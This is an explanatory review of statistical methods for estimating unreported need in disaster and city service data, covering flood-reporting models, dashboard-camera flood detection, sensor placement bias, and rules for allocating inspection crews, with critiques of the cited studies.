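They then applied it to property losses from floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and wildfires in SHELDUS, a database of losses in US counties, for 2016 to 2023. The proxies were changes in land cover visible from satellites, such as built-up land turning to water. Nobody knows the true losses, so this exercise can't show whether the corrections were right. The paper is also inconsistent about which hazard has the most distorted records, giving floods in the text and wildfires in a figure caption.

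The county estimates are absolute values, which is a bigger problem for allocating aid. They show how far a county's recorded loss is from that of similar counties, but not whether it is too high or too low, and an agency would need to know that before moving any money.

The same idea could in principle calibrate posts or hotline calls, with satellite images of flooding as the proxy. But the proxy would have to measure need as well as flooding, because the same flood damages a mobile home more than a well-built house.

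### Borrowing from similar cities

Where a city has few posts of its own, Ma and colleagues borrow labelled posts from similar cities. A post from the city itself has a weight of 1 when the model learns. A post from similar city j has the weight

exp(γsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsₖ)

where sⱼ measures how similar city j is, the sum covers all the cities the model borrows from, and γ controls how strongly it favours the closest matches. These weights can let borrowed posts dominate. If a town has 10 posts and a similar city with a weight of 0.3 has 1,000, the borrowed posts count for 30 times as much as the town's own.

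The test used 28,267 wildfire tweets from 29 Californian cities. Ma and colleagues compared the adjusted models with a single model for all cities, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed posts and false alarms.

| Sentiment | One model for all cities | Adjusted for each city |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.47 |
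| **Average** | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The average improved because the adjusted models were better at recognising positive and neutral posts. They were worse at recognising negative ones, a category that includes fear, danger, evacuation stress and property damage. The adjustment could therefore make a tool meant to find people in trouble less effective.

The evidence that the method is fairer is also limited. Ma and colleagues show that borrowing tweets from other places gave smaller cities a more balanced mix of positive and negative examples. Chico, for instance, had no negative tweets of its own. But adding negative tweets from elsewhere would balance the mix even if it didn't make the model more accurate for Chico.

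None of this estimates a reporting rate, but a similar method might, by using rates from comparable neighbourhoods in a city that logs duplicates. The results from New York and Chicago are a reason for caution, because a model trained on data from New York, where higher-income areas report faster, would adjust Chicago's figures in the wrong direction.

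## Inferring need where no report arrived

Scaling up a district's reports does not help if it sent none, so researchers have to judge need there from other evidence, such as conditions in neighbouring areas, inspections, photographs or a sudden change in how much people post.

### Using neighbours to interpret silence

Floods tend to cover adjoining areas, so a tract with no reports probably flooded if every tract around it did. Agostini and colleagues built this idea into a model of street flooding in New York, adapting one that ecologists use to map species from incomplete sightings.

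Each census tract i has a hidden state, Aᵢ, which is +1 if the tract flooded and −1 if it stayed dry. The states follow an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, where each atom tends to line up with those next to it. Here it makes tracts that share a border more likely to have the same state. Given the states of all the other tracts, the chance that tract i flooded is

Pr(Aᵢ = +1 | all other tracts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

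where S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. The parameter θ₀ controls how common flooding is, and θ₁ controls how strongly neighbouring tracts resemble each other.

The other half of the model covers reporting, using the probability ψ introduced earlier and assuming no false reports. Agostini and colleagues fitted one version with the same ψ everywhere and another in which ψ depends on six characteristics of the tract:

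ψᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁X₁ᵢ + … + α₆X₆ᵢ)))

The characteristics are population, median age, median income, and the shares of graduates, White residents and owner-occupied homes.

If all six neighbours of a silent tract flooded, S is 6. With the paper's estimate of θ₁ = 0.15 and an invented θ₀ of −0.2, the formula gives the tract a flooding probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or 0.80. Bayes' rule then lowers this probability to allow for the tract's silence.

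| Flooded neighbours | Chance of flooding before considering silence | After silence, ψ = 0.2 | After silence, ψ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0 of 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

When no report arrives from a tract where people rarely report, the estimated probability of flooding there depends almost entirely on neighbouring tracts. If residents usually report, the lack of a report lowers that probability below 50%, even when the surrounding tracts are flooded.

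### Fitting the model

The example assumes that the analyst knows which neighbours flooded. In practice many of them are silent too, so the model has to estimate all the tracts together. Agostini and colleagues did this by Gibbs sampling, which starts with a random map of flooded and dry tracts and revises it over many rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. For each silent tract, calculate the chance of flooding from its ψ and the current states of its neighbours, then mark it flooded or dry at random with that chance. Tracts that sent a report always count as flooded.
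2. Among the tracts now marked as flooded, use a regression to estimate how reporting depends on the six characteristics. This gives a new ψ for each tract.
3. Adjust θ₀ and θ₁ to suit the new map.

The third step is the hardest because the probability of a whole map includes a constant, which is a sum over all 2²²²¹ possible maps of the city's 2,221 tracts. The sampler simulates an extra map in each round so that the constant cancels out. The researchers ran the procedure three times, discarding the first 20,000 rounds and keeping the next 40,000. A tract's estimated probability of flooding is the share of the kept rounds in which it is flooded.

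This works only if neighbouring tracts resemble each other. If θ₁ were zero, the model could not distinguish a city with few floods from one with many unreported floods. Agostini and colleagues therefore initially assumed that θ₁ was close to 0.1, with a spread of 0.03. After fitting the model to Hurricane Ida's reports, they estimated 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.21. If the spread is a standard deviation, as their description suggests, the 95% interval before they used any data ran from about 0.04 to 0.16. The reports raised the estimate but did not make it more precise, so the estimate of how far flooding spreads still depends heavily on the initial assumption.

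The model also ignores terrain and drainage. It assumes every tract has the same chance of flooding, apart from the influence of its neighbours. If tracts with many homeowners also flood more often, the model will wrongly estimate that homeowners report more readily.

Agostini and colleagues found one sign of this problem. When they used population density as the only characteristic, denser tracts seemed less likely to report a flood. They suggest this is because sparsely populated tracts are larger and have more land that can flood. This association disappeared when they divided the city into rectangles of similar size. Most of the other associations kept the same direction with the rectangles, but few were statistically significant.

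### The Hurricane Ida test

For the Ida test, Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to early reports from 177 tracts and used it to predict which tracts would report later. Later reports came from 346 tracts. They compared the model with two simpler methods that don't separate flooding from reporting. One scores a tract by the share of its neighbours that have reported, and the other is a Gaussian process, a standard technique for smoothing values across a map.

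The test measures success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tract that later reported than to a randomly chosen tract that didn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

The researchers also ran 500 simulations on New York's real map and census data. They used the model itself to generate the floods and reports, so they knew which tracts without reports had flooded.

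| Method | AUC for later reports, Ida | AUC for unreported floods, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model, ψ varies with demographics | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Model, same ψ everywhere | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process | 0.629 | 0.501 |

On the real data, both versions of the model beat the simpler methods by a modest but statistically significant margin. Letting ψ vary with demographics did not improve the AUC, but it slightly reduced the average size of the errors.

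Demographics made a large difference in the simulation, but only because the researchers had built demographic differences into the data. All of the model's assumptions were true in the simulation, yet it ranked a flooded silent tract above a dry one in only 64% of pairs. It could perform worse on real floods if its assumptions are wrong, or better if the flooding is more tightly clustered than in the simulations.

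### Estimated reporting gaps and a test allocation

To find patterns that persist across storms, Agostini and colleagues combined results from Ida with those from Hurricane Henri in August 2021 and Tropical Storm Ophelia in September 2023. For each characteristic, they multiplied the three estimated distributions together, then divided out the extra copies of the starting assumption so that it counted only once.

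Tracts with more people, more White residents and more owner-occupied homes had higher reporting probabilities. On average, the probability where White residents live was 24% higher than where Black residents live, 18% higher than where Hispanic residents live and 12% higher than where Asian residents live. These figures compare neighbourhoods rather than individuals.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. The paper's appendix calculates the combined probabilities without α₀, the term for the overall level of reporting. Omitting it sets ψ at 0.5 for a tract with average characteristics. If the published gaps come from this calculation, they would be larger in a storm when few people report.

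The researchers then imagined an agency that could inspect 100 silent tracts and chose those with the highest estimated probability of flooding. When ψ was the same everywhere, the chosen tracts under-represented non-White residents and people without a high school degree. When ψ varied by demographics, the residents of the chosen tracts more closely matched the population of all silent tracts. The pattern was similar for other numbers of inspections and for poor residents and renters.

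### Why these tests can't confirm the floods

Like the fairness tests on rescue requests after Harvey, the Ida test measures success against reports rather than need. Suppose a model is right about two silent tracts:

| | Chance it flooded | ψ | Chance of a later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Tract B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A method that predicts reports well should rank A first, but a crew looking for flooded streets should go to B. A high AUC for predicting later reports is therefore weak evidence that a model can find unreported floods. This problem is common. *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data* (Qin, Jia and Farzan, 2026) describes most flood models as predicting either sensor measurements or flood reports.

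The choice between the two versions of the model greatly affects which tracts would get the 100 inspections, even though both versions predicted reports almost equally well. The Ida data can't show which set of inspections would have reached more flooded streets.

An allocation can match the population's demographics and still not match need. If non-White residents make up 60% of the people in silent tracts but 80% of those whose streets flooded, giving them 60% of inspections is too few. The Gaussian process also came close to the population shares, which Agostini and colleagues attribute to its choosing tracts almost at random. Purely random selection would match the population just as well on average, but it would send many inspectors to streets that had not flooded.

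### Adding government inspections

Inspections that don't depend on complaints can provide the missing check. Balachandar and colleagues used their New York inspection data in this way to estimate conditions in each tract. Their model is a graph neural network, which builds a numerical profile of each tract from its own data and from its neighbours. It also builds a profile of each kind of problem, such as rats or damaged streets. Multiplying the two profiles together, term by term, and adding the results gives the predicted inspection rating r, where a lower rating means worse conditions. The chance of a report is then

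Pr(report) = σ(αr + θ₁X₁ + … + θₘXₘ)

where the X terms are demographic characteristics and σ is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Where an inspector has rated a place, the model uses the actual rating and can learn how reporting varies with demographics at the same level of damage. Elsewhere it uses the predicted rating.

The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. The table shows the correlation between its predictions and the test data.

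| Trained on | Correlation with inspection ratings | Correlation with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Reports and ratings | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The version trained only on reports was more than twice as good at predicting reports but almost useless at predicting what inspectors found. This is strong evidence that success at one task is a poor guide to success at the other.

Most of the improvement came from the inspections. When the researchers removed most of the ratings, reports helped make up for the missing ratings on rodents but added little for the other four kinds of problem. Even the rodent result may not hold elsewhere. The researchers cite a study in Washington, D.C., where residents' reports did not accurately predict rodent inspection results.

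For a problem without ratings, such as flooding, the model assumes that demographics affect reporting as they do on average for the five types of problem that have ratings. Balachandar and colleagues showed that this could work by testing it on artificial ratings, which they generated so that reporting behaviour was similar across problems. The model also predicts a rating for each tract that does not change over time, so it is better suited to finding chronic problems than to mapping the damage from one storm.

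### Detecting floods in street images

Images can supply the negative cases that hotline reports lack, because a photograph of a dry street is evidence that the street was not flooded at that moment, while an absence of calls is not. Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, used 926,212 dashboard-camera images from 29 September 2023, when a storm flooded much of New York. The median census tract had 220 images, whereas the storm produced 2,171 flood-related calls to 311, on average fewer than one per tract.

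A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, classified each image by whether it showed more than a foot of standing water. The model had no special training on floods. It flagged 0.2% of the images, or about 1,850. A researcher then checked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged images by hand. A second, statistical model combined these checks with the first model's results, smoothed the estimates between neighbouring tracts, and could include outside data such as maps of where stormwater collects.

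Franchi and colleagues compared their estimates with 311 reports, flood sensors and the city's stormwater maps. They identified areas at high risk of flooding, home to 113,738 people, that these methods had missed. That figure is the total population of the areas. It doesn't show how many households had water indoors, which a dashboard camera can't see. The team has suggested locations for new sensors and has been discussing them with the organisation that installs the sensors.

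The hand checks matter because even a small error rate can distort the results when events are rare. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation* tested a different vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, on 13,485 images.

According to the paper, published in 2026, 98% of the images the model flagged showed a flood, but it flagged only 74% of the flood images. That collection had 2.6 flood images for every image without a flood. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the images without floods. If only one street image in 500 shows a flood, about 96% of the model's flags would be false alarms at the same error rates.

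Missed floods are harder to count than false alarms. Even if none of the 500 unflagged images in Franchi and colleagues' sample had shown a flood, as many as 0.6% of all unflagged images could plausibly have shown one. That would be about 5,500 missed floods, three times the number of images the model flagged. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a small sample of unflagged images would still leave a wide range for the number of missed floods.

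Coverage is still a problem, though a smaller one than with 311. Only 5.2% of tracts had fewer than 50 images, but most of the cameras belonged to ride-hailing drivers, who go where passengers are. They also avoid deep water and closed roads, so the worst-flooded streets may have few images from the height of the flood. Processing the images took about a week on six graphics processors, so an agency would need much more computing power or a faster model to use the method during a storm.

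### Learning from several kinds of problem

Zhou and colleagues also use independent records, but they focus on what different kinds of report have in common. They call their method anti-causal because it infers a cause, the number of real incidents, from its effect, the number of reports.

For each kind of problem, the model includes the number of incidents X, the number of reports Y, the neighbourhood's social characteristics Z, and a set of hidden reporting preferences W. It first learns how incidents and social characteristics lead to reports. Then, for a new area, it searches for the values of X and W that make this sum as large as possible:

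log p(Y | W) + log p(W | X, Z) + log p(X | Z)

The first term favours preferences that explain the reports. The second keeps those preferences close to the model's prediction for that neighbourhood and number of incidents, and the third rules out implausible numbers of incidents. The model shares part of the link between social characteristics and preferences across problems, so parking complaints can help in interpreting complaints about dirty streets.

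Zhou and colleagues tested the method on parking violations and unsanitary conditions in Manhattan, and on abandoned properties in Newark, New Jersey. The table shows the average error in standardised units.

| | Their method, trained on all three | Their method, trained on one | Agostini and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking violations | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Abandoned properties | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
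| Unsanitary conditions | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Training on all three problems reduced the error by 16 to 20% compared with training on one. The comparison with the flood model is less informative because Agostini and colleagues designed that model to work without ground truth and estimate whether an event happened, while the newer method learns from recorded incident counts.

The researchers treated parking tickets as the true number of parking violations and court hearings as the true number of unsanitary conditions, but these records are also imperfect. Tickets depend on where officers patrol, and both tickets and hearings may partly depend on complaints. If officials more often visit neighbourhoods that complain, a method can match the records and still miss problems elsewhere.

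The results by neighbourhood are more encouraging. For unsanitary conditions, raw reports were wrong by an average of 8.1 incidents in the quarter of tracts with the lowest social status and 5.3 in the quarter with the highest. The method cut these errors to 3.4 and 2.4, though the error was still larger in the lowest-status tracts.

Applying the method to floods would probably require some flood records. When Zhou and colleagues applied the shared part of the model, trained on two problems, to the third without further training, the errors rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. With further training on the third problem, the errors fell below those of a model trained on that problem alone. Training on parking complaints first could therefore reduce the number of flood inspections an agency needs.

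### Correcting for where people put sensors

Home weather stations send readings automatically, but only from places where someone has bought and installed one. In *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 stations in North Carolina and found more stations per person in richer areas. These areas also tend to be cooler, so a map based on the raw readings can underestimate the heat in poorer neighbourhoods.

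Their first method treats the number of stations as evidence about temperature. In simplified form, it assumes that

temperature in area r = μᵣ + fᵣ + error

expected stations in area r = population × exp(α₀ + α₁fᵣ)

where μᵣ is the temperature predicted from known features such as elevation, and fᵣ is the remaining local difference. If α₁ is negative, places that are hotter than expected have fewer stations. With α₁ = −0.5, for example, an area where f is one unit higher would have about 39% fewer stations per resident. An area with unusually few stations is then probably hotter than its neighbours' readings suggest.

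Kim and colleagues' second method first estimates station density, then uses it as an input to a separate temperature model. They checked both methods against detailed temperature maps of four cities from a federal campaign in which volunteers carried sensors along set routes. The table shows the average correlations with those maps.

| | First method, uncorrected | First method, corrected | Second method, uncorrected | Second method, corrected |
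|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Afternoon | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Evening | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper emphasises the afternoon improvement in correlation from 0.26 to 0.43. But the first correction made the morning estimates much worse, and neither correction improved the average correlation across the three times of day.

The first correction raised the evening correlation between census tracts from 0.09 to 0.49 in Durham but sharply reduced accuracy in Charlotte. This may be because the method uses a single α₁ for the whole state, although the link between income and stations was strong in some counties and almost absent in others. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the strength of the correction vary by location.

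A flood model that treated areas with no reports as the worst hit could fail in the same way. The correction helps only where missing data is actually linked to need, and an agency would have to check that link locally.

### Combining a reliable total with detailed reports

Sometimes an agency has a reliable figure for a whole region but only skewed data for the districts within it. *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (Guan, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two by adjusting the district data as little as possible to match the regional figure. The method allows for people's chance of responding to depend on the outcome itself, a bias that ordinary weighting by age or income can't correct.

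They tested the method on health and welfare data from an online survey. For enrolment in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, it reduced the average error in state estimates by 77% compared with the survey alone and by 31% compared with using the national figure for every state. For food assistance, where the survey was already accurate, it made little difference.

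One method adjusts local estimates to match a reliable regional total. Nobody has tested it on disaster reports, and a single total would be of limited use for ranking districts. Suppose two districts have the same number of homes, and an online survey finds flooding in 20% of responding households in one and 5% in the other. A reliable regional survey puts the true average at 20%. The simplest version of the method multiplies the odds of flooding in both districts by the same factor, about 1.8, which raises the estimates to 31% and 9%. This corrects the total but leaves the ranking unchanged. The agency would need separate totals or other evidence about each district to find out whether flooded households in the second district were much less likely to respond.

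### Treating sudden silence as a sign of damage

In the flood model, a lack of reports can only lower the estimated chance of a flood. But a sudden drop in social media posts can be evidence of a disaster, because it may mean that the power or phone network has failed.

Samuels (2020), in *Mind the Gaps*, tested this with more than 1.1 million tweets from nine cities hit by hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate in 2017. She divided the cities into hexagons of 10 square kilometres and compared each one's tweets during the storm with its normal activity. A standard way to write such a change is

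δ = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the number of tweets during the storm, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for a normal period. Ranking areas by δ puts the biggest increases first and the biggest drops last. Ranking them by the size of δ, ignoring its sign, puts both near the top.

Samuels compared the two rankings with federal assessments of damage to individual buildings. The second ranking matched the damage more closely, and its correlations were more often statistically significant. This supports including sudden drops as possible signs of damage, but it doesn't show that they are as good a sign as increases. Her supervisor, John Taylor, told Georgia Tech that explicit calls for help are critical and described silence as a secondary predictor.

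How much we can infer from a lack of posts depends on how unusual it is. Suppose an area has a 20% chance of serious damage before anyone looks at its posts. The table uses Bayes' rule to update that chance, with invented probabilities.

| Area | Chance of silence if damaged | Chance of silence if undamaged | Chance of damage, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally busy | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% |
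| Often quiet | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Normally busy, but evacuated | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |

In the busy area, silence more than triples the estimated chance of damage. In the others, it adds very little.

Evacuation is therefore a serious source of false alarms. More than 6 million people left their homes before Irma, and activity probably fell in many of the places they left, whether or not the storm damaged them. Samuels also found that average activity was 40 to 70% higher at weekends, so an ordinary Monday can look like a collapse if the baseline is a weekend. Public holidays have a similar effect.

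Where people post little, an area can go silent by chance. An area that averages two tweets a day will have none on about 14% of ordinary days if tweets arrive independently, so about 14 of every 100 such areas would be silent on a typical day. An alert triggered by silence would need a higher threshold or a longer period of silence in these places, and either would delay help.

Tweets with false locations can hide a real drop in posting from a disaster area. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, Samuels found an unusually large share of tweets that appeared to come from the island but probably didn't. Power and communications there had almost completely failed, so a tool that relied on these locations might have shown people still posting normally. She therefore left Maria out of the final analysis.

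Another part of Samuels's dissertation looked at whose posts disappeared in Houston during Harvey. Measures of social vulnerability, such as poverty, disability and limited English, explained much more of the variation in tweeting during the storm than they had on normal days. The analysis didn't account for damage, so some of the drop may have occurred because vulnerable areas were harder hit. But the results suggest that an agency can't use how much a district's residents post in an ordinary week to predict how well social media will cover that district in a disaster.

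## Allocation rules and data collection that allow for under-reporting

An agency must send out crews before it has a perfect estimate of how readily people in each district submit reports. It needs an allocation rule that works reasonably well when the estimate is wrong, and it can often reduce the error by collecting a small amount of better data.

### Dividing by an uncertain reporting probability

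In the two-district example, dividing District A's 300 reports by 0.30 and District B's 150 by 0.10, the correct values of ψ, gives the true numbers of flooded homes, 1,000 and 1,500. The correct split of the 45 crews is then 18 for District A and 27 for District B.

In practice the agency would have only an estimate of ψ. The table shows what happens when that estimate is correct for A but uncertain for B.

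| ψ assumed for B | Estimated flooded homes in B | Crews in A | Crews in B | True flooded homes per crew in A | True flooded homes per crew in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 30 | 15 | 33 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 44 | 67 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 1,500 | 18 | 27 | 56 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 11 | 34 | 89 | 44 |

Assuming a reporting rate of 0.15 instead of 0.10 is a large error, but the resulting split is still much closer to equal than the one based on raw reports. Assuming 0.05, an error of the same size, does more harm because it doubles the estimate for B and leaves A with twice as many flooded homes per crew. Dividing by a small reporting rate magnifies any error in it, so corrections are least reliable for the districts with the lowest rates.

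This also affects how to combine several guesses at the probability. If 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 seem equally likely, the expected number of flooded homes in B is the average of the three resulting estimates, about 1,830. Dividing by the average probability gives only 1,500.

A rough correction can achieve most of the gain in speed. If doubling a district's crews halves its delay, as assumed earlier, the fastest allocation sends about 20 crews to A and 25 to B. Compared with that allocation, the correct split by need and the mistaken split of 22.5 crews each both increase the total delay across all flooded homes by about 1%. Sharing crews by raw reports increases it by 21%.

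### What a random field check adds

The agency could also send inspectors to a random sample of homes in B, whether or not anyone there has reported damage. If 30 of 200 sampled homes are flooded, the estimated share is 15%, or 1,500 of the district's 10,000 homes. The usual 95% range for a share p from a sample of m homes is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

which here is about 10% to 20%, or 1,000 to 2,000 flooded homes. B should then get between 22.5 and 30 crews. Comparing this range with the 150 reports also puts ψ between 0.075 and 0.15. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many inspections.

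The formula assumes that inspectors pick homes independently across the district. They would save time by visiting ten streets and checking 20 homes on each, but neighbouring homes tend to flood together, so the twentieth home on a street adds little information. If the correlation between homes on the same street is 0.2, the range widens to roughly 400 to 2,600. Visiting only streets with complaints would be worse, because the estimate would probably be too high however many homes they checked.

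A random check also works in a district with no reports, where dividing the number of reports by ψ always gives zero. If a random sample of 200 homes included none that had flooded, the district could still have some flooded homes, but probably no more than about 150.

### Comparing allocation rules

Crews may work faster in one district than another, so planners must choose between helping the most people and treating districts equally. In this example, a crew going street by street can visit 40 flooded homes a day in A but only 30 in B, where homes are further apart. In the formulas, C is the number of crews, cᵢ is the number sent to area i, nᵢ is the need there, and vᵢ is the number of flooded homes a crew can visit there in a day.

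| Rule | Objective |
|---|---|
| Corrected shares | cᵢ = C × nᵢ / Σnⱼ, with each n estimated as reports / ψ |
| Most homes visited | Maximise Σ min(vᵢcᵢ, nᵢ) |
| Equal coverage | Make vᵢcᵢ / nᵢ the same in every area |
| Protect the worst-served area | Maximise the smallest vᵢcᵢ / nᵢ, using the highest plausible nᵢ |
| Reserve | Keep R crews for areas without reports and apply another rule to the other C − R |

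The next table gives the results after one day if 1,000 homes are flooded in A and 1,500 in B. The rule that protects the worst-served area allows for up to 2,000 flooded homes in B, the top of the range from the field check.

| Rule | Crews in A | Crews in B | Homes visited in A | Homes visited in B | Total visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by raw reports | 30 | 15 | 100% | 30% | 1,450 |
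| Most homes visited | 25 | 20 | 100% | 40% | 1,600 |
| Corrected shares, ψ in B assumed to be 0.15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 90% | 45% | 1,575 |
| Corrected shares, correct ψ | 18 | 27 | 72% | 54% | 1,530 |
| Equal coverage | 15 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 1,500 |
| Protect the worst-served area | 12 | 33 | 48% | 66% | 1,470 |
| Equal coverage with 3 crews in reserve | 14 | 28 | 56% | 56% | 1,400 |

Equal coverage reaches 100 fewer homes than the most productive allocation, or about 6% fewer. But it reaches more homes than allocating crews by raw reports, which sends A five more crews than it can use. So an agency that allocates by raw reports could be fairer and reach more homes by switching to equal coverage.

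The total number of homes visited is a poor guide to whether an agency's correction is right. The total is higher with the wrong ψ than with the correct one, because the error moves crews to the district where they work faster.

If need were known exactly, protecting the worst-served area would give the same result as equal coverage. When need is uncertain, it limits the harm if an area's need turns out to be higher than estimated. If B turns out to have 2,000 flooded homes, this rule visits at least 48% of flooded homes in each district, compared with 45% under equal coverage. That gain is small compared with the 12 percentage points of coverage that A loses if B has only 1,500. The rule makes more sense when the worst case is much worse than the central estimate, or when people could die while waiting.

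Each crew assigned to the reserve forgoes about 33 visits per day. Crews searching without addresses in a district with no reports may find fewer than 33 flooded homes a day, at least at first. The main reason to keep a reserve is that such a district gets no crews under any rule based only on reports.

### Inspecting to learn as well as to help

Sending inspectors wherever flooding seems most likely helps the most people that day, but it may teach the agency little. One simple alternative gives each area the score

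estimated chance of flooding + k × uncertainty of that estimate

where k sets how much the agency values information. For example, one tract might have an estimated chance of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.30. If k is zero, the first tract gets the visit. If k is 1, the second wins by 0.80 to 0.65. If the estimates are right, each such choice costs a tenth of a flooded tract found, on average, in exchange for learning about a place the agency knows little about.

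Some visits should also be random, with a known chance of selection, so that the agency can correct its records. An agency might inspect the 50 streets its model ranks highest and a random 50 of the other 500, and find 40 flooded streets in the first group and 5 in the second. Each street in the random sample represents ten, so the estimated total is 40 + 5 × 10 = 90. Without this weighting, the records would show 89% of the flooded streets in the model's top 50, when the true share is probably closer to 44%. Retraining on unweighted records could then create a feedback loop that sends crews back to the same places.

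*Scaling the Queue*, the 2026 study of complaints in New York, proposes similar safeguards, including giving extra weight to census tracts where the city has recently escalated few complaints and regularly escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints. The random sample would reveal when the city misjudges a complaint, but not problems that nobody complained about.

### Tree inspections in New York

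New York's parks department has come closest to using estimates of under-reporting in practice. One of its staff co-wrote the study of duplicate reports about street trees, which also measured how quickly the city responded to reports. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from the incident to the completed work was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, according to Liu and colleagues. The time before the first report is an estimate, but it was about as long as the delays before inspection and repair.

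The remedy depends on which stage causes the delay. People in the Bronx report these problems quickly, but the city is slow to resolve them, so a campaign to encourage reporting there would not address the main cause of delay. Liu and colleagues calculate that cutting inspection and repair delays to a day each in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island would bring those boroughs level with Brooklyn. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting or inspections that don't wait for a report.

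They suggest three changes:

- Rank incidents of the same type by when they probably happened rather than by when someone reported them.
- Give more staff to neighbourhoods with long reporting delays.
- Send inspectors to places that report little, without waiting for complaints.

With the earlier estimates for hazardous trees, the first change would subtract 2.2 days from the report date in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, so a Queens tree reported a day after a Manhattan one would go first. This should help on average, but the estimates predicted the delay for individual trees poorly.

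Liu and colleagues write that the department was "actively considering" all three changes and using the researchers' estimates to inform its decisions. They report no results from implementing any of the changes, so it is unclear whether the changes have brought faster help to any neighbourhood.

A follow-up study, *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024), tested how the department could divide its inspectors and examined the city's public promises to respond to each type of problem within a set time. The promises did not reliably predict actual response times. The city allowed 14 days for hazards and 8 for illegal tree damage, but inspectors generally reached hazards sooner.

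The researchers simulated different ways of dividing inspectors between boroughs and types of problem. For each combination of the two, they calculated

cost = urgency × [share inspected × median days to inspection + 100 × share never inspected]

so that never inspecting a problem counts the same as a 100-day wait. The overall cost multiplies each figure by the number of incidents and adds the results. The measure of inequality takes the gap between the boroughs with the highest and lowest cost for each type of problem, then adds the gaps.

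They chose policies using 2019 data and tested them on later years. In the table, 1 is the city's actual performance that year, and lower is better.

| Policy | Overall cost, 2021 | Inequality, 2021 | Overall cost, 2022 | Inequality, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient in 2019 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Most equal in 2019 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

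Every policy beat the city's actual performance on both measures. On the 2019 data, the balanced policy had about 1% higher overall cost than the most efficient one and a little over half as much inequality. Liu and Garg explain that long delays in one borough also raise the citywide cost, so reducing them lowers both cost and inequality. Letting inspectors move freely between boroughs brought only a modest further gain.

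These results are encouraging for routine work but are weaker evidence about disasters. Liu and Garg left out 2020 because a large storm dominated that year's reports, and the city doesn't follow its normal procedures in such emergencies. The gains also come from simulations, although these used real requests and the real number of daily inspections.

A more basic limitation is that the study measures response times from the first report. If inspectors reached hazards five days after a report in both Manhattan and Queens, service would count as equal, but the average tree would have been dangerous for 7.2 days in Manhattan and 9.3 in Queens. The study also leaves out incidents that nobody reports. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to their method if it wanted to equalise the total time from hazard to inspection.

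### Software for complaint queues

*Scaling the Queue* applies reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, to complaints handled by New York's Department of Buildings. The software decides, for example, whether to send an inspector about a faulty boiler or defer the complaint. Part of its score rewards equal treatment of richer and poorer areas:

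equity score = −|E_high / N_high − E_low / N_low|

E is the number of complaints correctly escalated in each income group, and N was originally the number of complaints. The score is highest, at zero, when both groups have the same share of their complaints escalated. With this term included, the software treated income groups almost equally but handled about 4 to 7% fewer complaints.

But this test has the same weakness as the fairness tests on rescue requests after Harvey. If residents complain about 60% of serious problems in one area and 30% in another, the second area gets half as much help per problem even when the equity score is perfect. The study acknowledges that its measure inherits gaps in reporting unless someone corrects them first, and lists this correction as the highest priority for future work.

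It also proposes a formula for the correction, which appears to work backwards. The formula estimates the reporting probability as

1 − duplicates / all complaints

so more duplicates mean a lower estimate. In the method from Liu and colleagues that it cites, more duplicates over the same period mean that people report more readily. The difference is large in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with 50 reported incidents each.

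| | Quick to report | Slow to report |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 40 | 10 |
| All complaints | 90 | 60 |
| Estimated incidents, Liu and colleagues' method | 58 | 103 |
| Estimated incidents, formula in *Scaling the Queue* | 162 | 72 |

An agency that used this formula would move help away from the neighbourhood that under-reports.

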